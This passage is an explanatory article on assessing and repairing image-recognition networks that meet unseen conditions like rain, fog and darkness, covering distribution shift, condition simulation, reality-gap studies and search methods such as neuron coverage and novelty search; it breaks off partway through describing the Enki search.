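# Assessing and repairing trained neural networks under environmental conditions missing from their training data

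## What does it mean for a trained network to meet an unseen condition?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. Engineers use such networks to recognise objects in photographs, detect pedestrians from a car's camera and grade medical scans. After delivery, the network often stays fixed while the scene in front of the camera keeps changing. In *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Langford (2022) trained a network to sort photographs into ten categories, and it classified 91% of the test photographs correctly. He then added a simulated raindrop to a photograph of an automobile. The network still answered "automobile" with one drop but gave a wrong answer with a different drop, and nobody could have predicted from the 91% accuracy which drop would cause the error.

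An environmental condition is a phenomenon, such as rain on a lens, that changes the input to the network but not the correct answer. An automobile photographed through a wet lens should still be classified as an automobile. The condition is unseen if neither the training data nor the validation data contains an example of it.

### From pixels to an answer

Langford's photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 labelled images of 32 by 32 pixels. For the network, an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and these numbers pass through a stack of layers. Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, describe the usual arrangement: an input layer that takes in the data, an output layer that delivers the decision, and hidden layers in between. In its simplest form a layer computes

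h = a(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W a table of weights, b a list of constants called biases, and a a fixed non-linear function, the activation function. A common choice replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the positive ones alone. The resulting numbers h, the activations, are the input to the next layer. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which sweep one small set of weights across the whole picture, but the principle is the same.

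The last layer produces one score z for each category. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax function converts scores of 5, 2 and 1 for three categories into shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. People read the largest share as the network's confidence, which is risky because the shares always add up to 100%. A network with ten categories divides that 100% among them even when the image is pure static, so a high share doesn't prove that the input resembles anything in the training data.

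The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. It needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. For classification this is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single image is −log p, with p the share that went to the correct category. A share of 93.6% gives a loss of 0.07, a share of 1% gives 4.6. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight w, how the loss L changes when w changes a little, and moves the weight a small step downhill:

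w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The step size η is the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, and Langford's network trained for 200 epochs with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. The developers set only the goal for the final output and do not directly control what any single hidden layer responds to. This is a large part of why nobody can tell just by reading the finished weights how a raindrop will affect the output.

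### What a test score covers

Engineers divide their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to compute the gradient steps and the validation set to make choices such as the number of layers or which version of the network to keep. They use the test set only to measure the final score. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on ordinary test images, without the condition.

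With 10,000 test images, 91% is a precise figure, good to within about 0.6 of a percentage point. But it is an estimate of something quite specific. Write P for the distribution from which the training examples come, f for the network and ℓ for the loss. The quantity that training tries to make small is the risk,

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

that is, the average loss over everything P could produce. Training can only lower the average over the examples at hand. The test set then checks the result on fresh draws from the same P. If rain brings inputs from another distribution Q, the relevant number is R_Q(f), and no step of the procedure has measured it.

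A network's accuracy on clean test images can be a poor guide to its accuracy under an unseen condition. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 networks of one design (ResNet-50) on the ImageNet photograph collection. The training procedures were identical except for the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. Accuracy on clean images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. Under a strong change of contrast, the average was 9.1%. Across the 50 networks, clean accuracy had no clear correlation with accuracy on the altered images, so choosing the network with the best clean score would have given an engineer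 little or no help in finding one that was accurate on pixelated images.

They attribute this to underspecification, meaning that many different settings of the weights fit the training distribution about equally well, and training returns one of them more or less by accident. Two networks can therefore perform equally well on clean photographs but differ on degraded ones, because they depend on different visual cues.

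These results come from 2020 networks at the harshest level of an artificial benchmark, so the size of the drop can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The variation between networks is harder to dismiss, because it also appeared when the change in conditions was real. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten networks for grading retinal photographs, again identical except for the random start of their last training stage, on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The ten scores varied more on these images than on the ordinary test set, and by more than the smaller number of images would explain.

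Sometimes the training data are misleading, and the resulting fault can raise a network's test score. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Test photographs from the same clinics also contain these marks.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the very large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It concludes that, despite their size, these networks are still limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. This conclusion is general and includes no figures for fog or rain.

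### Which kind of change is at issue

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution in training and the distribution in use. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* classifies shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation p(y|x) between an input and its correct label stays the same. The chapter's example is a classifier for cats and dogs that is trained only on photographs and then used on cartoons. In label shift, the frequencies p(y) of the labels change while each category looks the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, the meaning of a label changes; the chapter's example is the names of soft drinks across the United States.

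New classes are a separate problem from new environmental conditions. If the training data covered some breeds of dog and a photograph shows another, the network has no output for the right answer, and making it more robust to bad weather won't add one. At best, it can flag the input as unfamiliar.

Fog, glare, darkness and dirt on the lens are covariate shifts, which the assessment and repair methods in the following sections mainly address. Real weather can cause other kinds of shift at the same time. Heavy rain, for example, blurs the image and also reduces the number of cyclists on the road, so both changes may contribute to a drop in accuracy measured on rainy footage.

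Much here depends on the assumption that correct answers stay the same. If every image once labelled "cat" counted as "dog" from tomorrow, and the reverse, someone who saw only the images could not detect the change. *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses this case to argue that no method can guarantee a robust classifier without some assumption about how the two distributions relate. Assuming that correct answers stay the same is reasonable for environmental conditions, since a car in the rain is still a car. Repairing a network from unlabelled images also requires this assumption.

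### A condition as a transformation

Langford puts the idea into a formula:

x' = T(g, x)

Here x is an ordinary sensor reading such as a clear photograph, T is a procedure that adds the condition, and x' is the same reading with the condition present. The list g, called the context, holds the parameters of one specific form of the condition. For a raindrop these are position, radius and blur. The context {x = 0.5, y = 0.5, radius = 0.1, blur = 0.02}, where x and y now stand for the position, describes a slightly blurred drop in the centre of the image with a radius of a tenth of the image. Many benchmarks reduce g to a single severity number, often from 1 to 5. The pixelated images of D'Amour and colleagues were at severity 5.

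The practical gain is that labels carry over. If the label of x is "automobile", the label of x' is "automobile" too, and so every labelled test set becomes a labelled test set for rain at no cost in human work. One can then measure the average loss for any chosen context,

R(g) = E[ℓ(f(T(g, x)), y)],

with (x, y) from the ordinary data. There is a limit to this. Langford's drops on CIFAR-10 images could have a radius of up to 9 pixels, which makes them 18 pixels wide in an image of 32, and a drop of that size can hide a small object entirely. The label is then formally right and practically useless. He advises leaving such images out of any training set.

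Langford calls a condition a "known unknown" when someone can write down T for it, which describes its appearance, but its effect on the network has to be found by experiment. He met the same situation without simulation on a small wheeled robot, whose camera and network had found 94.8% of the people and deer in its validation photographs. Detection got worse in dim light or with a bright lamp behind the objects. Dim light is easy to describe, but nobody knew beforehand exactly what lighting would be good enough.

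Other phenomena are ones that nobody anticipates. *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the whole frame, because the training data had no such pictures. Once the failure is known, it is easy to write a T for it (crop and enlarge), but nobody has a reason to do so before then. Simulation therefore cannot cover these unknown unknowns in advance, and protection against them has to come from monitoring the system in operation.

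In an adversarial attack, someone looks for a small disturbance δ, usually too faint for a person to notice, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). Shafique and colleagues treat this as a security problem, and failures caused by the environment, with no attacker present, as a reliability problem. The attacker of a CIFAR-10 network can adjust all 3,072 input values separately and aims for the worst result, whereas a raindrop has only four parameters, which nobody chooses to cause an error. An engineer who searches for the most harmful raindrop is doing the same kind of search as an attacker, but over only those four parameters.

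### Two tasks, and what the repairer has to work with

Assessment means finding out how the original network, as delivered, behaves across the contexts of a condition. One average is not enough because there are so many contexts. For the driving photographs that Langford used, which are 1,242 by 375 pixels, counting positions, radii and blurs in whole pixels gives about 578 million different single raindrops, each of which may matter for some images and not for others. There are too many to test them all, so he developed a search method, Enki, to pick out the informative ones.

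Repair means changing the network, or the system around it, so that it performs better under the condition. The risk is harm, meaning that the repair makes accuracy worse on some inputs. The repairs someone can make depend on what they have access to.

The maker of a network can change its weights, but a customer who rents it over the internet often sees only its answers. Yang and colleagues note that for language models offered this way, even the output probabilities are often unavailable. The customer can still clean up the input beforehand or check the answer afterwards. With a language model, the customer can also include a few worked examples in the input, a technique called in-context learning that leaves the weights unchanged.

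The original training data may also be unavailable, because they were private or the supplier kept them. Someone who has the data can mix old examples with new ones when repairing the network, and can check whether the repair has harmed performance on the old task. Without the data, that harm is hard to detect.

Labels are scarce even when images are plentiful. A car driving through fog collects thousands of foggy images, but somebody has to mark the pedestrians in them before they can serve as ordinary training data. Time and computing power are also limited once the car is on the road. Shafique and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which training runs on powerful rented servers and the finished network runs on a small device with tight limits on memory and energy. A car entering a fog bank lacks the weeks and the data centre that a manufacturer has when preparing the next software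 release.

One option is to retrain the network from scratch with the condition included. Langford did this, starting from fresh weights and transforming about half of the images in each epoch. This is practical for a small network, though 200 epochs of 50,000 images still require ten million passes of an image through the network. For large networks, the amount of computation can rule this option out, and retraining is impossible without the original data.

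Retraining from scratch also has a less obvious drawback, which follows from the 50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues. The new network is another of the many that fit the data equally well, and it may behave differently from the old one under pixelation or any other condition that the tests leave out, so all the earlier assessment needs repeating. Training the existing network for a few more steps (fine-tuning) changes it less, and *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends this when conditions change gradually, as when a traffic camera's lens slowly wears.

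Neither course helps if the data contain nothing about the condition. The classical correction for covariate shift gives each training example a weight,

β(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where q(x) is the probability of the input in use and p(x) its probability in training. Examples typical of the new situation then count for more. For an input that never occurs in training, p(x) is zero and the weight would have to be infinite, and in any case there is no example to attach it to. Langford's network had already had the standard treatment of shifted and flipped copies of its training images, and the raindrop still defeated it. Information about rain has to come from somewhere else, and if there are no photographs of it, the obvious candidate is a simulation.

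## How can a condition be simulated when no data show it?

Physicists can describe how droplets in the air scatter light, so a program can approximate the effect of fog on any clear picture, even without photographs of fog. Simulating a condition means writing down the transformation T(g, x), which can be anything from one line of arithmetic to a large generative network. The more elaborate transformations make more convincing pictures, but an engineer needs simulated fog to make the network fail where real fog would, and a convincing picture doesn't guarantee that. The reality gap is the difference between a simulated condition and the real one, as it affects the network.

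### Arithmetic on pixels

The simplest transformations ignore what the picture shows. To change brightness, a program adds the same number to every pixel. To change contrast, it computes

x' = m + c·(x − m)

where m is the mean brightness of the image, so that c = 0.5 moves every pixel halfway towards the mean. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and noise adds random numbers. All of this works on any labelled dataset and costs almost no computing time.

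A single number sets the strength of the simulated condition, so an engineer can increase it step by step. *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* recommends such sweeps with NRTK, Kitware's open-source toolkit. The user loads a network and a dataset, applies blur, haze, noise or a lighting change at many strengths, and looks for the point where accuracy starts to collapse. Although Kitware, which published the article, has an interest in the toolkit's success, it presents the sweeps as a way to decide which real data to collect and doesn't claim that they fully replace real data.

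Night is hard to simulate by changing pixel values alone. A camera sensor catches fewer photons in the dark, so the picture is dim and grainy. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, imitate this by lowering the pixel values and then adding random noise from two sources, the photons and the camera's electronics. A daytime street photo altered this way still has daytime shadows and unlit headlights.

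### Fog as a formula

For fog there is a standard optical model, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, applied to thousands of street photographs:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

J is the brightness of a pixel in the clear picture, and I is its brightness in the foggy one. The distance from the camera to the object the pixel shows is d. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the fog replaces the rest with its own brightness A, the atmospheric light. The attenuation coefficient β, measured per metre, sets how thick the fog is.

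Visibility, by the usual definition, is the distance at which t has fallen to 5%. Solving exp(−β·d) = 0.05 gives d = 2.996/β, so β = 0.03 per metre means a visibility of about 100 m. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) stands in front of a light wall (0.6), and the fog has brightness 0.9. Ignoring the small gap between coat and wall, the formula gives:

| Distance | Transmission t | Coat | Wall | Difference |
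|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear air | 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 m | 74% | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 50 m | 22% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

The term A·(1 − t) is the same for the coat and the wall, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving their original difference multiplied by t. At 50 m, about 22% of the pedestrian's original contrast remains.

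Many simple fog effects ignore distance and apply the same haze, and so the same t, to the whole picture. If the engineer picks 22%, that is right for the pedestrian at 50 m, but real fog would leave 74% for the one at 10 m and 5% for the one at 100 m. The test is then too hard for near objects and too easy for distant ones. Any other single value of t would also be right at only one distance.

The words for fog density are not standard either. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) labels β = 0.03 "light fog" on a scale that runs up to 0.12, a visibility of 25 m. Sakaridis and colleagues made five versions of their dataset, with β from 0.005 to 0.06, and 0.03 is the second densest. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below a kilometre. Results for "light fog" are therefore hard to compare unless they are reported with β or the visibility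 in metres.

### Where the distance comes from

An ordinary photograph does not record distances, so Sakaridis and colleagues used Cityscapes, a collection of stereo street scenes in which an object's shift between the left and right pictures gives its depth. The raw depth maps had large holes and errors. To repair them, the researchers first discarded pixels whose colours disagreed between the two views. They then cut the picture into roughly 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a plane to the depth in each reliable patch. They gave each unreliable patch the plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour.

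Depth errors are a particular problem at the edges of objects, where they can give a nearby car the fog of the distant building behind it. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reduced these errors by using the outlines of labelled objects, which usually coincide with jumps in depth. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoided them by adding fog to computer-generated streets, for which the exact depth is known. The resulting fog looks more realistic, at least in a comparison by eye, but the streets are artificial as well as the fog.

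Even with perfect depth, the formula makes other assumptions. It uses one constant A, which is reasonable in daylight but wrong at night, when the light comes from lamps. It also assumes equally thick fog everywhere, so it can't produce fog banks. Sunny photographs are unsuitable because the formula doesn't remove their hard shadows and high contrast, and the output doesn't look like real fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected overcast scenes, and only those where the program had taken A from a patch of actual sky. This left 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled Cityscapes images.

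### Blur, light and raindrops

Kar and colleagues extended the use of depth to a set of 20 effects called 3D Common Corruptions, named after Common Corruptions, an older and widely used set of flat effects that ignore the geometry of the scene. For example, the flat version of motion blur smears the whole picture equally. The 3D version turns the picture into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera along a short path and blends the views, so near objects smear more than distant ones, as they do from a moving car. Lighting changes need a full 3D model of the scene, in which the program can place a new lamp and compute the shadows.

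For photographs without depth data, a second network can estimate the depth. Kar and colleagues tested a network on 1,280 images with effects rendered from true depth and from estimated depth, and found a correlation of 0.79 between its errors in the two cases. Estimated depth makes the method usable on ordinary photo collections such as ImageNet, but the depth network's mistakes end up in the test images.

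A raindrop on the lens calls for a different technique because it bends light, so the pixels it covers show a distorted image of another part of the scene. Langford used ray tracing, which follows each ray backwards from the image to the place it came from. He simplified the drop to a stationary hemisphere, so it always appears as a circle. Real drops also run down the lens and leave streaks, depending on the wind and the lens's tilt and curvature.

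Simulating a drop from a photograph necessarily simplifies it, because a real drop also collects light from outside the camera's field of view, which the photograph does not record. Langford put real water on a lens and printed the pictures next to his simulated drops, and the two look alike. He assumed that the reality gap was small enough to ignore and did not measure it.

### Simulators and generative networks

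One can also render the entire scene instead of altering a photograph. *FogDrive* (2026) is a dataset from the driving simulator CARLA, with fog at three calibrated densities for both the camera and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The labels need no manual annotation because the program placed the cars itself. But the first release has no labels for pedestrians or cyclists, and its documentation advises checking any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

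Some changes, such as the look of a street after snow, are hard to write as a formula, but a network can learn T from examples. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls such networks models of natural variation and used a design named MUNIT for part of his work. A MUNIT network trains on two sets of images, such as summer and winter streets, which need no labels and need not show the same places. It learns to separate an image's content from its style and can then combine the content of a summer image with a winter style.

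This approach requires pictures of winter, but if the original network's training data has no snow, they can come from elsewhere, such as the internet. Robey also tested learned models on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. The engineer has less control with this approach, because the context g is now a list of style numbers with no physical unit and can't be set to a visibility of 100 m.

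Text-guided image editors can simulate conditions missing from the available data because others have already trained them on a huge variety of captioned images. One common method adds random noise to a photograph, then has the network remove it, guided by a sentence such as "the same street in a sandstorm". Adding more noise makes the storm more visible but may also change other parts of the scene, such as the parked cars.

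A generative world model does this for moving scenes. It is a network that has learned from video to predict the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions, so the simulated scene changes when the car brakes. Such models are useful for events too rare for a test fleet to wait for. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) mentions one example, the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. The company, which operates driverless taxis, combines simulation with tens of thousands of miles of driving in real snow and with closed-course tests of situations such as losing grip on ice. Its use of simulation is some evidence that the method is worth the effort, since Waymo is a large operator. But the post doesn't explain how Waymo generates its simulated scenes or give figures on how well they match reality, so readers can't judge from it how far to trust the results.

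### Has the label survived?

A simulated test is useful only if the original label still fits the new image. Formulas such as the fog model move nothing, so a pedestrian stays where the label puts her, but she may become invisible. The formula can be used to check for this. At β = 0.06 and 60 m, the transmission is 2.7%, and the contrast between the dark coat and the light wall shrinks to about 3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Missing the pedestrian should then not count as the network's error, though the miss is still worth knowing about if the network is used in a car. An engineer can set a minimum transmission in advance and report objects below it separately. For a raindrop, the equivalent limit is on the share of the object it covers.

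Generative networks need closer checking because they can remove a cyclist, add one, or turn a van into a truck. The most dependable check is for people to look at a random sample of the generated images without knowing the original labels. If they find no wrong label in 300 images, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, but if they check only ten, the limit rises to about 26%.

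A second network can check far more images, for instance by marking the objects in the clear and altered versions and comparing the two. But that network may also perform badly on snowy images. If it marks a cyclist in the clear version but not in the altered one, either the generator removed him or the checker missed him, and a person has to decide which. The network under test should never serve as the checker, because discarding every image on which its answer changes would discard the very failures the test is meant to find.

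Sakaridis and colleagues had 20,000 clear street images without precise labels, so they ran a network on them and used its predictions as labels for the foggy versions. Predictions on clear images can also help test a network without labels. If the network detects a bus in the clear image but not in the foggy version, at least one prediction is wrong, usually the one for the foggy image.

### Do simulated failures predict real ones?

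All of this assumes that a network that fails in simulated fog also fails in real fog. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) gave reason to doubt this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, both simulated corruptions and new collections of unaltered photographs.

They first had to separate robustness from general quality. Suppose one network falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore worked out which shifted accuracy b one would expect from a standard network with a given clean accuracy, and defined effective robustness as the surplus:

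ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − b(acc_clean(f))

Among the specially trained networks, effective robustness to simulated corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. In one exception, combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 percentage points on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

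This result shows that average performance over simulated fog, blur and noise doesn't measure robustness to every kind of shift. The study left open whether robustness to simulated fog predicts robustness to real fog, because its natural shifts were new photo collections and video frames, not weather conditions. People have read the result as a judgment on simulation in general, which is broader than the study supports.

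Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that the choice of corruptions matters. They sorted 40 corruptions into six families, such as blurs and colour distortions, by whether training against one corruption also helped against another. They then drew thousands of small test sets from these families and compared 21 networks' results on them with the same networks' results on natural shifts. With six corruptions from only two families, the average correlation with results on the set of artistic renditions was 0.635. It rose to 0.678 with six corruptions from six families, and to 0.707 with eighteen from all six. These correlations can't be compared directly with the much lower figure of 0.24, because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without the correction that Taori and colleagues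 applied.

Real weather entered the comparison with Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took networks for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a category such as road or person, all trained on Cityscapes. They tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 flat effects of Common Corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a collection of real driving photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For each pair they computed how closely the two sets of scores agreed across networks:

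| Simulated effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| average of all 15 | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| snow | snow | 0.867 |
| frost | fog | 0.680 |
| fog | fog | 0.349 |
| brightness | night | 0.270 |

The simulated snow looks quite unlike real snow, yet it has the highest correlation in the table. The simulated fog does worse than a half-transparent photograph of frost. It is therefore risky to judge a simulation by its appearance or its name. The fog result may well be weak because the simulation ignores depth, but Agnihotri and colleagues didn't test depth-aware fog. Rain has no counterpart among the 15 effects, so there is no figure for it.

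Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather. This seems too strong. The scores are raw, so part of the agreement may come from better networks doing better on everything, a problem that Taori and colleagues had corrected for. A correlation across networks also only helps with choosing between networks. Someone with a single network wants to know whether it will miss the same pedestrians in simulated and real fog, which would require comparing its results in the two conditions image by image.

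Fewer studies have tested whether depth-aware effects are realistic. Kar and colleagues compared their effects with those produced by Adobe After Effects, a professional program, on 200 images, and the network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. But the comparison covered only images with parts out of focus, not fog, and both versions were simulated.

Training gives indirect evidence of how realistic depth-aware simulated fog is, since a network can learn from it about real fog only what the two have in common. Sakaridis and colleagues tested a segmentation network on 101 photographs of real fog, scoring the overlap between its regions and the correct ones. Further training on simulated fog raised the score from 34.9% to 37.8%. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that object detectors trained only on simulated fog did slightly worse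 on real fog than a detector trained only on clear weather. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the training differ, but neither suggests that the gap between simulated and real fog has closed.

A small real sample is enough for a rough check of a simulator. With 100 labelled photographs of real fog, one can measure an accuracy near 70% to within about 9 percentage points. That is too coarse for fine comparisons, but it would show that a simulator predicting 90% is wrong. Without any real sample, failures in simulation are more informative than successes. If the network misses a pedestrian in mild simulated fog, engineers can investigate that specific weakness, whereas a good score may only mean that the simulation left out whatever makes the real condition difficult.

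## How are the failures found among all possible forms of a condition?

Langford's driving photographs alone allow about 578 million different simulated single raindrops, so engineers test a small selection. How they choose it largely determines which failures they find.

### Grids and random samples

The obvious ways to search are to test a grid, with a few evenly spaced values for each parameter, or a random sample. Both work for one or two parameters but can miss failures when there are more. Suppose a network fails only when every parameter lies within a certain fifth of its range. These contexts make up 4% of the total with two parameters, but only 0.0064% with six. If a share s of all contexts fails, n random draws find none of them with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so about 3/s draws are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

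| Parameters | Failing share | Random draws for a 95% chance | Grid with five values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 74 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1,871 | 625 |
| 6 | 0.0064% | about 46,800 | 15,625 |

The grid seems to need less computation only because its spacing happens to match the width of the failing region, which nobody knows beforehand. If the region covers a tenth of each parameter's range, a grid over six parameters needs a million points to be sure of hitting it. Testing each point may require running the network on a thousand altered images.

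Six parameters is realistic because a raindrop has four, and brightness and contrast add two. When Langford drew contexts at random, the network stayed accurate on most of them. A search does better if it uses earlier results to choose the next context, but this requires defining what to search for.

### Activating more neurons

Programmers often measure which share of a program's lines their tests have run, because a fault in a line that never runs can't show up. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, looked for an equivalent for neural networks. Counting lines of code doesn't help, since for most of the systems they tested a single random input ran all of the code. They counted neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

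coverage = (number of neurons with output above t for some x in the test set) / (number of all neurons)

Neuron coverage depends heavily on t, the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), coverage is 67% at t = 0, where four neurons count as active, and 17% at t = 0.75, where only one does.

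DeepXplore works with several networks that do the same job. It takes a photograph on which they all agree and changes the pixels step by step, using the same kind of gradient as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. To turn network j against the others, the program increases

Σₖ≠ⱼ pₖ(x) − λ₁·pⱼ(x) + λ₂·n(x)

where pₖ(x) is the share that network k gives to the original category and n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The first two terms drive the networks apart and the third raises coverage. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The user can restrict the changes, for example to different lighting.

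One steering network correctly turned left on a road picture but turned right, towards the guard rail, on a slightly darker version. Across 15 networks, DeepXplore took about a second on an ordinary laptop to produce each failing input.

The method needs no labels because it looks for inputs on which the networks disagree, and when two networks give different answers, at least one is wrong. But if thick fog makes all of them miss the same pedestrian, the method won't detect the failure. When the condition is simulated, testers can avoid this problem by checking the networks' answers against the clear image's label, which also holds for the altered image.

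*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepTest, a program that tests driving networks by combining image transformations with a greedy search, which always takes the step that immediately increases neuron coverage the most. DeepTest checks the results with a metamorphic relation, a rule about how two outputs should compare. Here, the steering angle should stay nearly the same when only the weather in the picture changes.

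### Does coverage lead to failures?

Coverage is a useful target only if raising it reveals more failures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100%, and that failures remain undiscovered after that. This seems to conflict with DeepXplore, where a single random input covered less than 10% of the neurons and the generated tests covered 34.4% more than the same number of random ones. Differences in the networks and thresholds may explain the conflict, but that sensitivity would be a problem for a measure meant to show when testing is complete.

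Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test sets with higher neuron coverage reveal more defects. They extended two standard adversarial attacks with a term that raises coverage by spreading activity more evenly over the neurons of a layer. They then generated 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images in total, using eight networks for digits, small photographs and steering. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44 cases, higher coverage was associated with less natural-looking images.

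This study counts successful attacks as defects, so its result is weak evidence about rain. Langford provides better evidence for environmental conditions. He compared neuron coverage with accuracy for each context and found a strong positive correlation for brightness and contrast. Images that were harder for the network activated fewer neurons. Dark images send weaker signals into the network, so a search for high coverage moves towards bright, easy images. He found no clear relation for raindrops, probably because a drop alters only a small part of the image.

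*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the many failures found by the early tools mainly to the adversarial part of the search. In DeepXplore's formula, that would mean the first two terms account for most of the failures. The replication study *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) fits this explanation. A search driven by coverage found fewer defects than one that followed the gradient of the loss, and the examples it produced were no better for retraining.

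Defenders of coverage have mostly responded by proposing better coverage criteria. Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024), in *DeepKnowledge*, argue that some neurons matter much more than others. They run the network on its training data and on a shifted dataset, record which inputs each neuron responds to most strongly, and keep the neurons for which this changes little between the two. Their criterion then measures how many combinations of activity levels in these neurons a test set reaches. They report gains of up to 10 percentage points over other coverage criteria in detecting adversarial attacks. This shows that the measure reacts to unusual inputs, but not yet that searching for higher values would find more failures in fog.

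Another version, Neural Coverage, drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that more testing can reduce this coverage. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors ignore tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if the weaker pair comes first and 100 if it comes last. In experiments, the order changed the value by up to 10.42%. Neural Coverage also has no upper limit, so an engineer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

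Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, though they don't call it useless. The warning seems right, because an engineer with labelled images and a simulated condition can measure the network's errors directly and has little reason to pursue an indirect sign of them.

### Looking for the lowest accuracy

The direct alternative is to search for the context with the lowest accuracy. When contexts are described by only a few parameters, Bayesian optimisation is a common method. The program measures accuracy at some starting contexts and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts accuracy at other contexts and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It then tests the context whose accuracy could plausibly be lowest, adds the result to the model and repeats.

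Suppose the model predicts 60% accuracy for one raindrop, with an uncertainty of 3 points, and 70% for another, with an uncertainty of 15. A typical rule subtracts twice the uncertainty, giving 54% and 40%, so the program tests the second drop first. The method suits slow tests, such as full runs of a driving simulator, because it uses every result. It gets harder with dozens of parameters, since the model must then predict accuracy across large gaps between the measured points.

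Any search for a minimum tends to keep finding nearly the same failure. If large drops in the centre of the picture are the worst, the program may return fifty slightly different large central drops, and the engineer learns nothing about other failures, such as small drops that make deer look like horses. A greedy search can also get stuck at a context that is worse than its neighbours but far from the worst overall.

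### Enki: looking for different behaviour

Novelty search, a method from evolutionary computing, rewards a candidate for being unlike what the search has already found, rather than for lowering the network's accuracy. Langford and his adviser, Betty Cheng, based Enki on it. Enki judges candidates by how differently they make the network behave, which may not match how different the raindrops look.

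Enki describes each context with two lists of numbers, a genome and a phenome. The genome contains the context's parameters, such as position, radius and blur, each scaled between 0 and 1. The phenome describes what the network does under that context. Enki computes it by applying the context to a sample of training images and running the network on them. Langford recorded neuron coverage, the activation pattern and the F-score of each category, which is a combined measure of missed and false identifications. The activation pattern is a list with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one.

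The search starts with random contexts and repeats the same steps in every generation:

1. It compares contexts in small tournaments and selects as parents those whose behaviour is more unusual.
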